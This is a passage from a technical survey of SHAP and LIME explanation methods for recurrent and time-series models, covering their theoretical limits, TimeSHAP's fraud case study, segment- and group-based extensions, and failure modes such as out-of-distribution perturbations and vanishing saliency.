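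Deep SHAP saves time by using the structure of a neural network. It computes Shapley values for each simple part of the network, such as a single activation function, and turns them into ratios of credit to change in input. It then multiplies these ratios backwards from the output to the inputs, as DeepLIFT does. Chen and colleagues class the results as biased but free of sampling noise. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the results depend on how the network arranges a calculation. For a product of three inputs that are all 1, with a baseline of 0, the exact Shapley values are 1/3 each. If the network multiplies the first two inputs before the third, the layer-by-layer rule gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. On the alarm model, the same rule would first split the credit equally between the query and the hidden state, then divide the state's half between the two alarms. The query would get 1/2 and each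 alarm 1/4, whereas the exact Shapley values are 2/3 for the query and 1/6 for each alarm.

### What a SHAP value does not license

A SHAP value does not measure what would change if the feature were removed. Each alarm, for example, has a value of 1/6, but silencing one of them changes nothing.

The conditional version can give a non-zero value to a feature the model ignores, as in the example of $u$ and $w$. A feature the model uses can also have a value of zero under the marginal version. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model with two features and data points that all lie on a ring. The output varies with both features around the ring, yet the first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on it. The marginal version combines values from different cases, which produces points off the ring,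 and they chose the model's outputs at those points so that the first feature's contributions cancelled out.

They were criticizing the common practice of averaging the size of a feature's SHAP values over a data set and dropping the feature if the average is small. They had to design their cancellation, so nobody knows how often ordinary training produces one. Their remedy, which takes little computation, is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing SHAP values. They prove that a small average then does mean the feature has little effect on the output. The proof also covers Kernel SHAP, however poorly it approximates the exact values. But shuffled rows may describe cases that never occur, so the new average is a less useful measure of which features matter in real cases.

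A SHAP value also does not show how the output would change if the feature changed slightly. For example, suppose a model's only feature, $u$, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. At $u = 0.5$, the models $f(u) = u$ and $f(u) = 1 - u$ both output 0.5, which is also their average output, so the SHAP value of $u$ is 0 in both. But raising $u$ slightly would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

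### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues; preprint 2022, published in PNAS 2024) generalizes this kind of example to attribution methods that, like SHAP, are complete and linear. Completeness is another name for local accuracy. Linearity means that if one model is the sum of two others, its credits are the sums of theirs.

The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about a model's behaviour near one input, such as whether a slightly higher value of a feature would raise the output. For a rich enough class of models, no rule for answering such a question from the attribution alone is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. For example, if a rule is guaranteed to correctly identify at least 80 per cent of the models for which the true answer is yes, there are models for which the true answer is no where it wrongly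 answers yes at least 80 per cent of the time.

The model class must contain models that behave alike near the input but differently elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Some of the values that replace an absent feature must also lie outside the input's neighbourhood.

The model of $u$ shows why these conditions matter. Its SHAP value at 0.5 is $f(0.5)$ minus the average of $f$ over the whole range. Bending the function near 0 or 1 changes the average and therefore the SHAP value, but not the slope at 0.5, so any slope can occur with any attainable SHAP value. If the model had to be linear with slope $b$, the SHAP value would be $b$ times the difference between $u$ and its average, and we could calculate $b$ from it unless that difference was zero.

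A defender of SHAP can fairly reply to the theorem that SHAP was never meant to measure slopes, and that it correctly divides the difference between this prediction and an average one among the features. But this doesn't justify the common practice of using SHAP to decide what an applicant should change or whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether raising $u$ from 0.5 raises the output, one can run the model at 0.5 and at 0.51.

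The theorem concerns the worst case in a class of models, so it does not establish how often SHAP misleads people about networks that ordinary training produces. The proof covers the marginal version of SHAP but does not settle whether the theorem holds for the conditional version.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study what an explanation adds for someone who already knows the prediction. They compare all the models that would have made that prediction with those that would also have received that explanation. They call the explanation informative if the second group is less able to fit random labels. By this standard, marginal SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but are informative for trees of limited depth when there are enough data points.

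This is because a marginal SHAP value depends only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the input being explained. With continuous features, almost no other input shares a value exactly, so a deep tree can behave in any way on the rest. The argument is weaker for features with few possible values. For example, only one of the alarm model's sixteen possible inputs differs from the observed input in every position.

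If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, SHAP recovers each function's contribution exactly, but the values are still uninformative in Günther and colleagues' sense if those functions can be arbitrarily deep trees. They suggest that developers disclose how simple or stable a model is, or give explanations for a whole region around a case. They doubt that, without such additions, current methods suit Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which provides a right to an explanation.

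*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines correlated features and retraining, and includes a proof checked by the program Lean. When two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on the first, and another run an equally accurate model that relies mainly on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between runs, while one that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features unranked. Switching to conditional SHAP does not remove the instability. Combining the attributions of many retrained models makes the ranking more stable, but the result describes the whole set of models, and a person who wants to contest a decision needs to know about the model that made it.

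## Extending SHAP and LIME from single inputs to sequences

Kernel SHAP needs a list of inputs it can switch on and off, and it is unclear whether a recurrent model's hidden state belongs on that list. Bento and colleagues describe three ways to deal with the hidden state and use the third in TimeSHAP, their version of Kernel SHAP for sequences.

### Three ways to treat the past

The simplest extension is to freeze the state at its actual value and alter only the current input. In the alarm model, the state before step 3 is $h_2 = 1$, and the players are $a_3$ and $q$. The output is 1 when the query is on and 0 when it is off, whether or not the third alarm sounds, so the query gets 1 and the third alarm gets 0. This is a fair account of what the last step added, but it leaves out the first alarm, which isn't a player. Bento and colleagues cite an earlier study that explained a model of intensive-care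 deaths in this way.

Another way is to treat the whole state as one more feature with its own baseline. The output is then $q \cdot \max(h_2, a_3)$. This is the same calculation as before with $h_2$ in place of $a_1$, so the query gets 2/3 and the third alarm and the state get 1/6 each. The past now gets some credit, but only as a whole. For a patient who has been in intensive care for a week, this attribution would show that the week mattered but not which hour did.

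TimeSHAP instead alters the inputs anywhere in the sequence and reruns the model from $h_0$. The query gets 2/3 and each alarm 1/6.

| Treatment of the past | $a_1$ | $h_2$ | $a_3$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State frozen | not a player | not a player | 0 | 1 |
| State as one block | not a player | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Whole sequence altered | 1/6 | not a player | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The last two rows agree because the state holds only the effect of the first alarm. If an alarm had also sounded at step 2, the state would still be 1, so the block calculation would not change. But the whole-sequence calculation would have three alarms, and would give 3/4 to the query and 1/12 to each alarm. Splitting the past into two players changes the credit given to the query and the last alarm, even though those two players are unchanged. The choice of players is therefore part of the explanation, and most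 later methods for sequences differ mainly in that choice.

### Events, features and cells

TimeSHAP arranges a sequence as a table $X$ with a row for each feature and a column for each event. A second table $B$ holds the baseline, which is each feature's average in the training data. To explain events, TimeSHAP replaces whole columns of $X$ with columns of $B$. To explain features, it replaces whole rows. If $D_z$ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that records which players are present, the altered tables are

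$$
\begin{aligned}
&X D_z + B(I - D_z) && \text{(events)}\\
&D_z X + (I - D_z) B && \text{(features)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The rest is the weighted regression of Kernel SHAP. TimeSHAP can also explain cells, which are single entries of the table.

The alarm model has two rows, one for alarms and one for queries, and three columns. With a baseline of zeros, the exact Shapley values are:

| Players | Credit |
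|---|---|
| Events | step 1: 0, step 2: 0, step 3: 1 |
| Features | alarms: 1/2, query: 1/2 |
| Cells | $a_1$: 1/6, $a_3$: 1/6, $q$: 2/3 |

Step 3 contains both an alarm and the query, so the output is 1 when step 3 is present and only then. When the alarms form a single row, they switch on and off together, so one alarm can't mask another's effect, and together they get as much credit as the query. An analyst who saw only the event values would conclude that the past played no part.

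A long table has too many cells to treat each one as a player. TimeSHAP first selects the events and features whose credit exceeds a threshold, then gives a separate player only to each cell where a selected event meets a selected feature. It lumps the other cells into a few groups. In an example with 60 events and 10 features, of which two events and three features pass the threshold, this leaves 13 players instead of 600. Bento and colleagues assume that the most important cells are those where selected events and features meet. But in the alarm model, the first alarm's event has no credit, so its cell does not get a separate player, even though the cell's exact value equals that of the third alarm.

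### Pruning old events

The number of coalitions doubles with every event, and the history of a bank account can run to hundreds of events. TimeSHAP therefore merges the oldest ones into a single player. It cuts the sequence in two, treats the older and the more recent part as the only players, and computes the older part's exact Shapley value from four runs of the model:

$$w_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{old}) - v(\varnothing) + v(\text{all}) - v(\text{recent})\big].$$

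The algorithm first cuts the sequence just before the latest event, then moves the cut back one event at a time until $|w_{\text{old}}|$ is below a tolerance $\eta$. The number of cuts grows only linearly with the length of the sequence.

This rule can fail when opposite effects within the older part cancel. Suppose a fraud model adds up the effects of events. A password change nine events ago raises the score by 0.3, an identity check at a branch six events ago lowers it by 0.3, and the current transaction raises it by 0.4. At the first cut, the older part has a total of 0, so the algorithm stops. The explanation would then credit only the current transaction, although the two earlier events each moved the score almost as much.

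Continuing through the remaining cuts would reveal this case, because the older part's value rises to 0.3 once the identity check is on the recent side of the cut. In a model that adds up effects, each event's credit is the difference between the older part's values at two neighbouring cuts. If the older part's value also stays below $\eta$ at every earlier cut, no single event in it can have a credit above $2\eta$. This bound isn't guaranteed when events interact, as they usually do in a recurrent network. Bento and colleagues plotted the values past the stopping point for two sequences. The older part's credit fell steeply with distance, consistent with the rule's assumption, but two sequences are too few to establish how rare cancellation is.

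### The fraud study

Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on a GRU that detects account takeovers. The data contained about 20 million events, of which roughly 70 per cent were logins, 20 per cent transactions and 10 per cent "enrolments", such as a changed password or a new device. On the test set, the model caught 79.9 per cent of the fraud and wrongly flagged 0.89 per cent of legitimate cases.

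The TimeSHAP paper measures the effect of pruning on a sample of 1,000 sequences that the model had flagged. It allows 32,000 coalitions for each sequence, enough to cover every coalition of about 15 players. For longer sequences TimeSHAP has to sample, and the paper measures the resulting noise by repeating each explanation ten times.

| | No pruning | $\eta = 0.01$ | $\eta = 0.025$ | $\eta = 0.05$ |
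|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of events | 138.5 | 23 | 14 | 9 |
| Longest sequence | 2,187 | 1,132 | 1,130 | 879 |
| Sequences with exact values | 10.0% | 36.5% | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| Relative standard deviation | 1.71 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

They chose a tolerance of 0.025. The relative standard deviation is the spread between runs divided by the average value, so at this tolerance the spread was still about as large as the values. Events with credit close to zero probably inflate the figure, since their averages are tiny. Even so, a user should rerun the explanation of a long sequence before relying on the credit given to any one event.

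Across all flagged sequences, the latest event contributed 0.28 on average, or 41 per cent of the model's score. The four events before it each contributed between 0.03 and 0.13 on average. Beyond the fifth event the average was near zero, but in many sequences an event between 5 and 20 steps back still had a high value. An earlier event can affect the output only through the hidden state, so these values are evidence that the GRU kept some information from it, but they do not show where in the state that information is held. The 41 per cent figure depends on the baseline, which replaces a missing event with an average one.

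Freezing the state limits an explanation to the current input, which can leave out the earlier events behind a score. In one flagged account with 286 events and a score of 0.84, the transaction under review contributed only 0.001. Most of the credit went to an enrolment four events earlier (0.48) and to the transaction just before the current one (0.24). The enrolment began a sequence familiar to fraud analysts, in which someone changes the account's settings, logs in and moves money. The model had already detected the theft before the current transaction arrived.

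In another flagged account, with 47 events and a score of 0.57, the current transaction received the most credit (0.36). Its unusually large amount, one of more than 2,000 cells in the table, accounted for 0.21.

The correct attribution is not known for any sequence in the study, so much of its support comes from analysts who found the explanations sensible. Their judgment is evidence that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful to the model. Two results provide stronger evidence. The client's age received high attribution on average, and a later audit found that false alarm rates differed for older clients. Two other features received zero attribution in every sequence, and Bento and colleagues checked the data and found that both were constant.

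TimeSHAP explains one output per sequence, but many medical models produce a new output at each step. Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition*, adapted it to a GRU that repeatedly estimates whether an intensive-care patient has a drug-resistant infection. The patients' records differ in length and have gaps, which a mask hides from the network. Their explanations highlighted several factors, including earlier cultures without resistance and the pattern of antibiotic use.

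### When exact values are within reach

Sampling and pruning would be unnecessary if there were a fast way to compute exact values. Whether one exists depends on how the model updates its state. Marzouk and colleagues found fast algorithms for weighted automata, in which each input multiplies the state by a fixed matrix:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} A_{x_t}, \qquad y = h_n \beta.$$

Here $h_t$ is a row vector, $n$ is the length of the sequence and $\beta$ is a fixed column vector. The memory of the alarm model fits this form if we write its state as $(1, 0)$ before any alarm and $(0, 1)$ afterwards. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024) point out in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* that such automata are equivalent to a class of recurrent networks without non-linear functions.

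For the baseline version of SHAP there is a short way to see why linearity helps. The Shapley weight of a coalition depends only on its size, so we need only the total output over all coalitions of each size. Let $H_t[k]$ be the sum of the states after step $t$ over all the ways to keep $k$ of the first $t$ inputs and replace the others by the baseline $x'$. Then

$$H_t[k] = H_{t-1}[k-1]\,A_{x_t} + H_{t-1}[k]\,A_{x'_t}.$$

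The first term covers the coalitions that keep input $t$, and the second covers those that replace it. Because the update is linear, updating a sum of states gives the sum of the updated states. A sequence of $n$ steps therefore needs about $n^2/2$ vectors instead of $2^n$ runs. Doing this computation twice, once with input $i$ always kept and once with it always replaced, gives the Shapley value of $i$.

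Marzouk and colleagues prove the more general result that an algorithm can compute baseline and marginal SHAP for weighted automata in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This holds even if the replacement values come from a hidden Markov model, a model of sequences in which an unobserved state changes from step to step and generates the data. Conditional SHAP is intractable in that setting, but Marzouk and de la Higuera had earlier found a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where each symbol depends only on the one before.

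A recurrent network with the ReLU function computes $h_t = \max(0,\, W h_{t-1} + v_{x_t})$. The maximum of a sum is not the sum of the maxima, so the shortcut fails. Marzouk and colleagues prove that exact values are intractable for such networks. Their proof starts from a network that outputs 1 or 0, with replacement symbols drawn uniformly at random. The marginal SHAP values add up to the network's output on the given sequence minus the fraction of all sequences of that length for which it outputs 1. A fast way to compute the values would therefore also quickly determine whether the network ever outputs 1, which is an NP-hard problem. For the baseline version, their proof builds a network that counts weighted votes, where the SHAP value of one voter shows whether that voter can ever change the result.

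These results concern the worst case and exact values. With 15 players, computing exact values for any network takes only 32,768 runs. The practical problem is therefore to reduce a sequence to a small number of players without losing what matters.

### Windows and segments

*WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2022) merges neighbouring time steps into windows and treats each window as one player in the Shapley calculation. For series of 120 hourly steps, merging ten steps at a time cut computing time by 80 per cent compared with Kernel SHAP. A variant, Dynamic WindowSHAP, uses narrow windows where the important steps lie and wide ones elsewhere. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) suggests using it to tell whether a model that predicts government defaults is reacting to a year of gradual decline or to a shock in the last week.

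Breaking the problem into smaller games can also save time. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) describes Time Consistency SHAP, which reduces the computation from the order of $2^{nd}$ to the order of $d \cdot 2^n$ by fixing the values already found for some intervals and masking the rest.

Fixed windows can cut a meaningful pattern in half, so several methods look for natural boundaries. LIME has the same problem when stretches of time take the place of superpixels. LIMESegment, a version of LIME for time series, compares short stretches of the series with one another and places a boundary where neighbouring stretches have different closest matches. *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) lets an explainer switch off frequency components or summary statistics of the series as well as stretches of time.

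*ShapeX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) learns a small set of typical shapes from the training data and uses the segments where they occur as players. It removes a segment by replacing it with a straight line between its two ends, which avoids the sudden jumps that zeros or averages can create. To save time, it considers only coalitions of segments that connect, directly or through others, to the one under study. That restriction suits a heartbeat, whose shape is local, but looks riskier for a recurrent model, where a distant event may matter only in combination with a recent one.

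Choosing segment boundaries carefully may not help much. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways to segment a series, using five data sets and four kinds of classifier. The number of segments mattered more than the method used to choose them, and segments of equal length usually did as well as or better than the others. Dividing each segment's credit by its length before assigning it to single time points improved the scores in most cases. None of the four classifiers was recurrent, so these results may not carry over to models with a hidden state.

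### Groups of variables

When a series has many variables, a player can also be a group of variables. *ShaTS* (2025) lets the user define the groups in advance. In a fault detector for industrial equipment, each sensor or actuator was one player. The time per explanation stayed practical as the input window grew to 60 steps, whereas computing a SHAP value for every entry and summing them by sensor soon took more than a second. The two procedures also measure different things. In the alarm model, the alarms get 1/2 as a group, but their separate cell values add up to only 1/3.

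*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) forms the groups from the data. It puts variables that depend on one another into the same group, then cuts time separately for each group wherever the distribution of its values shifts. Each player is one group during one segment. For electricity transformer data with seven variables and 128 steps, this gave about 24 players on average instead of 896 cells.

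GroupSegment-SHAP was compared with five other methods on four data sets, using an LSTM that reads each series in both directions. The test replaced cells with their averages, starting with those the explanation ranked highest, and measured how fast the model's error grew. GroupSegment-SHAP scored highest on all four data sets. On the transformer data, it scored 26.5, against 14.9 for TimeSHAP, 17.3 for WindowSHAP and 24.4 for the next-best method. It also ran 3.4 times as fast as TimeSHAP on that data.

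In a further experiment on the transformer data, with the variables grouped, dividing time at shifts in the data scored 25.9 and dividing it into equal windows scored 23.3. With each variable on its own, equal windows did better, at 20.8 against 18.2. The gain seems to come more from grouping the variables than from the choice of boundaries, which fits what Papadeas and colleagues found for other kinds of model.

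### Separate cells and forecast steps

Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, go in the opposite direction and treat every cell as a player. Their method is for forecasters that predict several steps ahead, and it gives each cell a separate credit for each forecast step. The quantity to share out is not the prediction but its accuracy:

$$v(S) = -\big(Y - \hat Y_S\big)^2,$$

where $Y$ is what actually happened and $\hat Y_S$ is the forecast when only the cells in $S$ keep their real values. A positive credit means that a cell made the forecast more accurate. Because the formula needs the true outcome, it can explain an error afterwards but can't explain a forecast when someone has to act on it.

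A window of 24 hours with 14 weather variables has 336 cells. Zhao and colleagues restore the cells one at a time in a random order, record what each adds, and then repeat this in the reverse order. One such pair of orders gives exact Shapley values if cells interact only two at a time. The alarm model has a three-way interaction between the two alarms and the query, so it does not meet this condition. Averaging the order $q, a_1, a_3$ with its reverse gives 1/2 to the first alarm and 1/2 to the query, instead of 1/6 and 2/3, so more pairs are needed.

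Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of redundancy by training a forecaster on two noisy copies of the same signal. They compared the credit each method gave the pair with the loss of accuracy from removing both. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, removing one at a time credited the pair with about half of that loss, while TempShap credited it with 104 ± 8 per cent. Shapley values do not always recover the full joint effect of redundant inputs, as in the example of the two alarms, whose combined credit was 1/3.

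In a deletion test on real data, TempShap's ranking of the cells beat one-at-a-time removal in 26 of 27 runs across three data sets and three kinds of model, including LSTMs. The test replaced deleted cells with their averages, as the explanation had done. When Zhao and colleagues instead replaced them with values that fitted the remaining inputs, the advantage disappeared. The realism of the altered sequences can therefore affect which explanation looks better.

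Tests with planted effects have a similar problem, because each method did best on data made from its own kind of player. Kim and Park built artificial series in which groups of variables mattered during whole segments, and their method, GroupSegment-SHAP, recovered those patterns 24 per cent better than the next best. They acknowledge that this design may favour it. Zhao and colleagues made one variable matter around step 9 of a 24-step window and another around step 17. On average, TempShap placed the two effects at steps 9.4 and 16.4, while GroupSegment-SHAP placed them at 13.0 and 11.5 because its groups could not separate the two variables. Nobody knows the right units for a real model in advance, so it makes sense to try more than one choice and check whether the conclusion holds.

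### Adding order and length to the explanation

All these methods change the values of events but not their positions, so they can't show that a model responds to the order of two events or the distance between them. *ReX* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) illustrates this with an LSTM that judges whether a sentence is positive. The LSTM rates "He never fails in any exam" as positive and a sentence about someone who never attends lectures and so fails exams as negative. Anchors, a method that looks for a set of words sufficient for the prediction, gives "never" and "fails" as the explanation for both.

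ReX adds to the explanation statements about the position of a word or the distance between two words. For example, a statement might be that "only" comes second or later, or that "fails" comes directly after "never". To test whether these statements matter, ReX creates altered copies of the sentence by deleting some words, which shortens it, or by swapping two words. It leaves the rest of the explanation method unchanged, so it works with LIME and Kernel SHAP as well as Anchors.

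Liu and Zhang measured how often each surrogate agreed with the model on altered inputs, for the LSTM and for a recurrent network that detects anomalies in heart recordings:

| | LSTM, sentiment | Recurrent network, anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| LIME with ReX | 75.1% | 80.1% |
| Kernel SHAP | 63.6% | 62.9% |
| Kernel SHAP with ReX | 86.1% | 77.4% |

With ReX, the share of altered sentences that an Anchors rule covered for the LSTM rose from 1.9 to 10.8 per cent, and the rules were slightly more accurate. In a user study, 19 computer science students saw explanations of five predictions and then predicted the LSTM's output on new sentences. They gave an answer more often with ReX than with ordinary Anchors, and the answers they gave were right 87.3 per cent of the time with ReX and 48.3 per cent with ordinary Anchors.

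ReX makes explanations slower to compute. For the LSTM, LIME took about 4 seconds per explanation with ReX, instead of 0.15. ReX also changes what Kernel SHAP computes. Shapley's formula assumes that any coalition of players can occur, but "never" can't come directly before "fails" in a sentence without "fails". The weights that ReX fits are therefore better read as coefficients of a richer surrogate than as a fair division of credit among words. To keep the number of statements manageable, Liu and Zhang considered only words within five places of each other in the sentiment tests, and only the 20 steps before the anomaly in the heart recordings. Their explanations therefore could not represent effects that a hidden state carries over longer distances.

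## Where the explanations fail on sequences

LIME, Kernel SHAP and most of their extensions to sequences replace parts of the input and rerun the model. The credit they assign therefore depends on the model's outputs for sequences that nobody recorded, many of which could never occur.

### Sequences the model never saw

If a patient's blood pressure, scaled to a variance of 1, has a correlation of 0.85 between neighbouring steps, the typical change from one step to the next is $\sqrt{2(1-0.85)} \approx 0.55$. Marginal SHAP fills an absent step with another patient's value, which is unrelated to the real value before it, so the typical change there is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. An altered sequence may contain dozens of these jumps, and the training data contain nothing like it.

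A recurrent model carries the effect of each jump forward. In the alarm model, if no alarm has sounded and a replacement value inserts one at step 1, the state stays at 1 through all the real, silent steps that follow. In an LSTM, an implausible value can close a forget gate and erase what earlier inputs wrote to the memory cell. The explanation then attributes to the replaced step a loss of memory that no realistic value would have caused.

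In *DynSHAP*, Anokhina, Jürß and Liò (2026) tested medical data for dependence over time. They study survival models, which use a patient's visits so far to estimate the probability of an event such as death by various later dates. One of their data sets covers 312 people with a liver disease, and the other has 500 multiple sclerosis records simulated from anonymised patient data. They paired each visit with the next and ran Granger tests, which check whether a feature's value at one visit helps predict a value at the next. They concluded that the features are not independent over time. The tests detect only linear dependence, and don't by themselves show that this dependence distorts an explanation.

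Their remedy, Temporal DynSHAP, draws each absent value from a linear prediction based on the previous step:

$$x_{t,f} = w_{t,f}^\top x_{t-1} + b_{t,f} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $x_{t,f}$ is feature $f$ at step $t$, $x_{t-1}$ contains all the features one step earlier, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The prediction uses only earlier values, so a drawn value can still be inconsistent with the real values at the next step.

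Anokhina and her co-authors tested this on 2,000 artificial patients, for whom they could compute reference SHAP values from the known distributions. They explained two models. DySurv summarises a patient's visits with an LSTM. Dynamic-DeepHit combines a recurrent network with attention, and also passes the latest measurement straight to its output layers. The table gives the root mean square error of each estimator:

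| Estimator | DySurv | Dynamic-DeepHit |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal DynSHAP | 0.0032 | 0.0273 |
| Kernel DynSHAP (marginal) | 0.0064 | 0.0135 |
| Random numbers | 0.0077 | 0.0265 |

Temporal DynSHAP halved the error for DySurv but doubled it for Dynamic-DeepHit, where by this measure it was no better than random numbers, even though the reference values came from the same kind of conditional sampling, which should have favoured it. On a simple additive model with independent inputs, the marginal estimators matched the exact values to within rounding error, while Temporal DynSHAP had an error of about 0.05. Anokhina and colleagues suggest that its regressions had fitted dependencies that did not exist.

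Marginal SHAP is still useful for finding out which inputs a model uses. But its explanation of why the model flagged a real patient is based partly on the model's outputs for patients who could not exist. Conditional sampling reduces this problem only with a good model of the data.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that better sampling would not be enough, because no flat list of scores can faithfully explain a time-series model's overall behaviour. It proposes judging explanations against a graph of dependencies, a standard that a list of scores fails by construction. The argument leaves open how well such a list can explain a single prediction.

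### What "local" means for LIME

LIME's altered copies are just as artificial. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) found statistically significant differences between them and the training data. It suggests using real training cases close to the one being explained. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) keeps the artificial copies but multiplies the model's probability for each one by a score for how normal the copy looks. As a result, a part can gain credit just because removing it makes the copy look odd, which lowers the adjusted probability.

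With sequences it is also unclear which copies count as close. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* raises the question of whether "local" should mean adjacent in time or similar in past values. LIME usually measures distance by the number of parts switched off, which captures neither. In the alarm model, the alarms (1, 0, 0) are one change away from both (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), so the two copies are equally close as inputs. But the readout receives the same final state, 1, from the first copy as from the original, and 0, the most different state possible, from the second.

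According to *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, LIME needs changes to how it divides the input into parts, how it samples and how it defines locality before it suits time series. Most work has gone into the division into parts. *TS-MULE* (2021), a version of LIME for forecasting models, switches off whole segments, though the paper acknowledges that a series is hard to segment without domain knowledge. Defining locality by the distance between hidden states would suit a recurrent model better, but LIME would then need access to the model's internals.

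### Explanations that jump between steps

Many monitoring models produce a new output at every step, and each output needs its own explanation. Neither LIME nor SHAP links one explanation to the next, and sampling adds noise, as repeated runs of TimeSHAP showed.

In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) applied 14 explanation methods to a model that predicts every five minutes whether an intensive-care patient will go into circulatory failure within 12 hours. Each record had 231 features and 2,016 steps, covering seven days. The model was a causal CrossFormer, a transformer restricted to past and present data. It reads the stored inputs directly and has no recurrent hidden state.

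Yadav and Subbian compared the explanation maps at steps 199 and 200 for one patient, and at steps 1,099 and 1,100 for another, while both patients were in circulatory failure. The maps from gradient, SHAP and ablation methods changed markedly in five minutes, which they consider too short for the patient's condition to have changed much. But they looked at only two patients and judged the maps by eye, not against the change in the model's output. Some maps also showed credit for inputs recorded after the prediction. Later inputs can't affect an earlier output of a causal model, so this credit probably came from a fault in the calculation.

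A jump in attribution can also be correct. Suppose someone queries the alarm model at both step 2 and step 3, and the alarms are again (1, 0, 1). At step 2 only the first alarm has sounded, so it and the query get 1/2 each. A second alarm sounds at step 3, and the first one's exact Shapley value drops to 1/6, even though the output and the hidden state are 1 at both steps.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a score for stability over time. If $E_t$ is the explanation at step $t$ and $d$ is a distance between explanations, then

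$$\Delta_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} d(E_t, E_{t+1}), \qquad \text{ERI-T} = \frac{1}{1+\Delta_T}.$$

The drift $\Delta_T$ is the average change from one explanation to the next, and a score of 1 means no change at all. They measured the drift on brain recordings, on movement data from phones and on electricity demand in Norway:

| Drift $\Delta_T$ | Brain recordings (feed-forward network) | Movement (feed-forward network) | Electricity demand (LSTM) |
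|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SHAP | 0.0121 | 0.0114 | 0.8752 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.0263 | 0.0140 | 0.9481 |
| Random scores | 0.0042 | 0.0021 | 0.0061 |

Deep SHAP's score is about 0.99 on the first two data sets and 0.53 on the third. Only the third model is recurrent, but its data are different too, so the comparison doesn't show whether the LSTM caused the instability.

The bottom row is a bigger problem for the metric, because random scores get a higher stability than either real method. An explainer that always returns the same list gets a perfect score, as Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge. In another of their tests, multiplying each input by its gradient scored only 0.21, yet a linear model built on the features it ranked highest had an $R^2$ of 0.87. Features from the constant explainer gave an $R^2$ of about zero. Stability is therefore no evidence of faithfulness, and low stability is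 hard to interpret without knowing how much the model's output changed.

*A Hilbert-Valued Functional Decomposition Framework for Explaining Time-Dependent Outputs* (Langbein, Koenen and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing methods because they explain each output time in isolation. In its framework, the credit at one time is a weighted sum of the credits at all times, and the user chooses the weights. In the paper's example, a model forecasts a patient's blood lactate over 24 hours, and one feature represents a shock at hour 10. Weights based on correlation spread that feature's credit over the surrounding hours. This suits a doctor who wants to understand a phase of the illness, but for someone reviewing a single alarm, it could smooth away a real and sudden change in what drove the model.

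### Credit that piles up on recent steps

In the intensive-care study, gradient and SHAP methods assigned the most credit to the current step and almost none to earlier steps. There is a mathematical reason to expect this from gradient methods in recurrent models.

The simplest such method, gradient saliency, scores each input by the size of the output's derivative with respect to it, $|\partial y_T / \partial x_{t,i}|$. This is the rate at which the output responds to a very small change in the input. An early input can reach the output only through the chain of states, so the chain rule gives

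$$\frac{\partial y_T}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial y_T}{\partial h_T}\,\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

Each factor between two states is a Jacobian, a matrix of how much each number in one state affects each number in the next. An input from 20 steps ago has 20 of these factors. If each shrinks the signal to 0.8 of its size, about 11 per cent remains after ten steps and about 1 per cent after 20. This decay, which *Advances in Optimizing Recurrent Networks* (2012) describes as exponential, makes simple recurrent networks hard to train.

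Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out the factor for an LSTM. Once the terms that pass through the weight matrices have faded, they obtain

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot \big(1-\tanh^2(c_t)\big) \odot f_t .$$

The product shrinks with distance because none of its three terms can exceed 1, but this approximation exaggerates the decay. Along the memory cell's own path, each step multiplies the gradient by the forget gate alone, and the other two terms apply only once, at the end. With forget gates at 0.99, 82 per cent of the gradient survives 20 steps. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) likewise finds that more of the Jacobian terms remain large enough to matter when a network keeps information for longer. Saliency can therefore vanish in an LSTM, but it does not have to.

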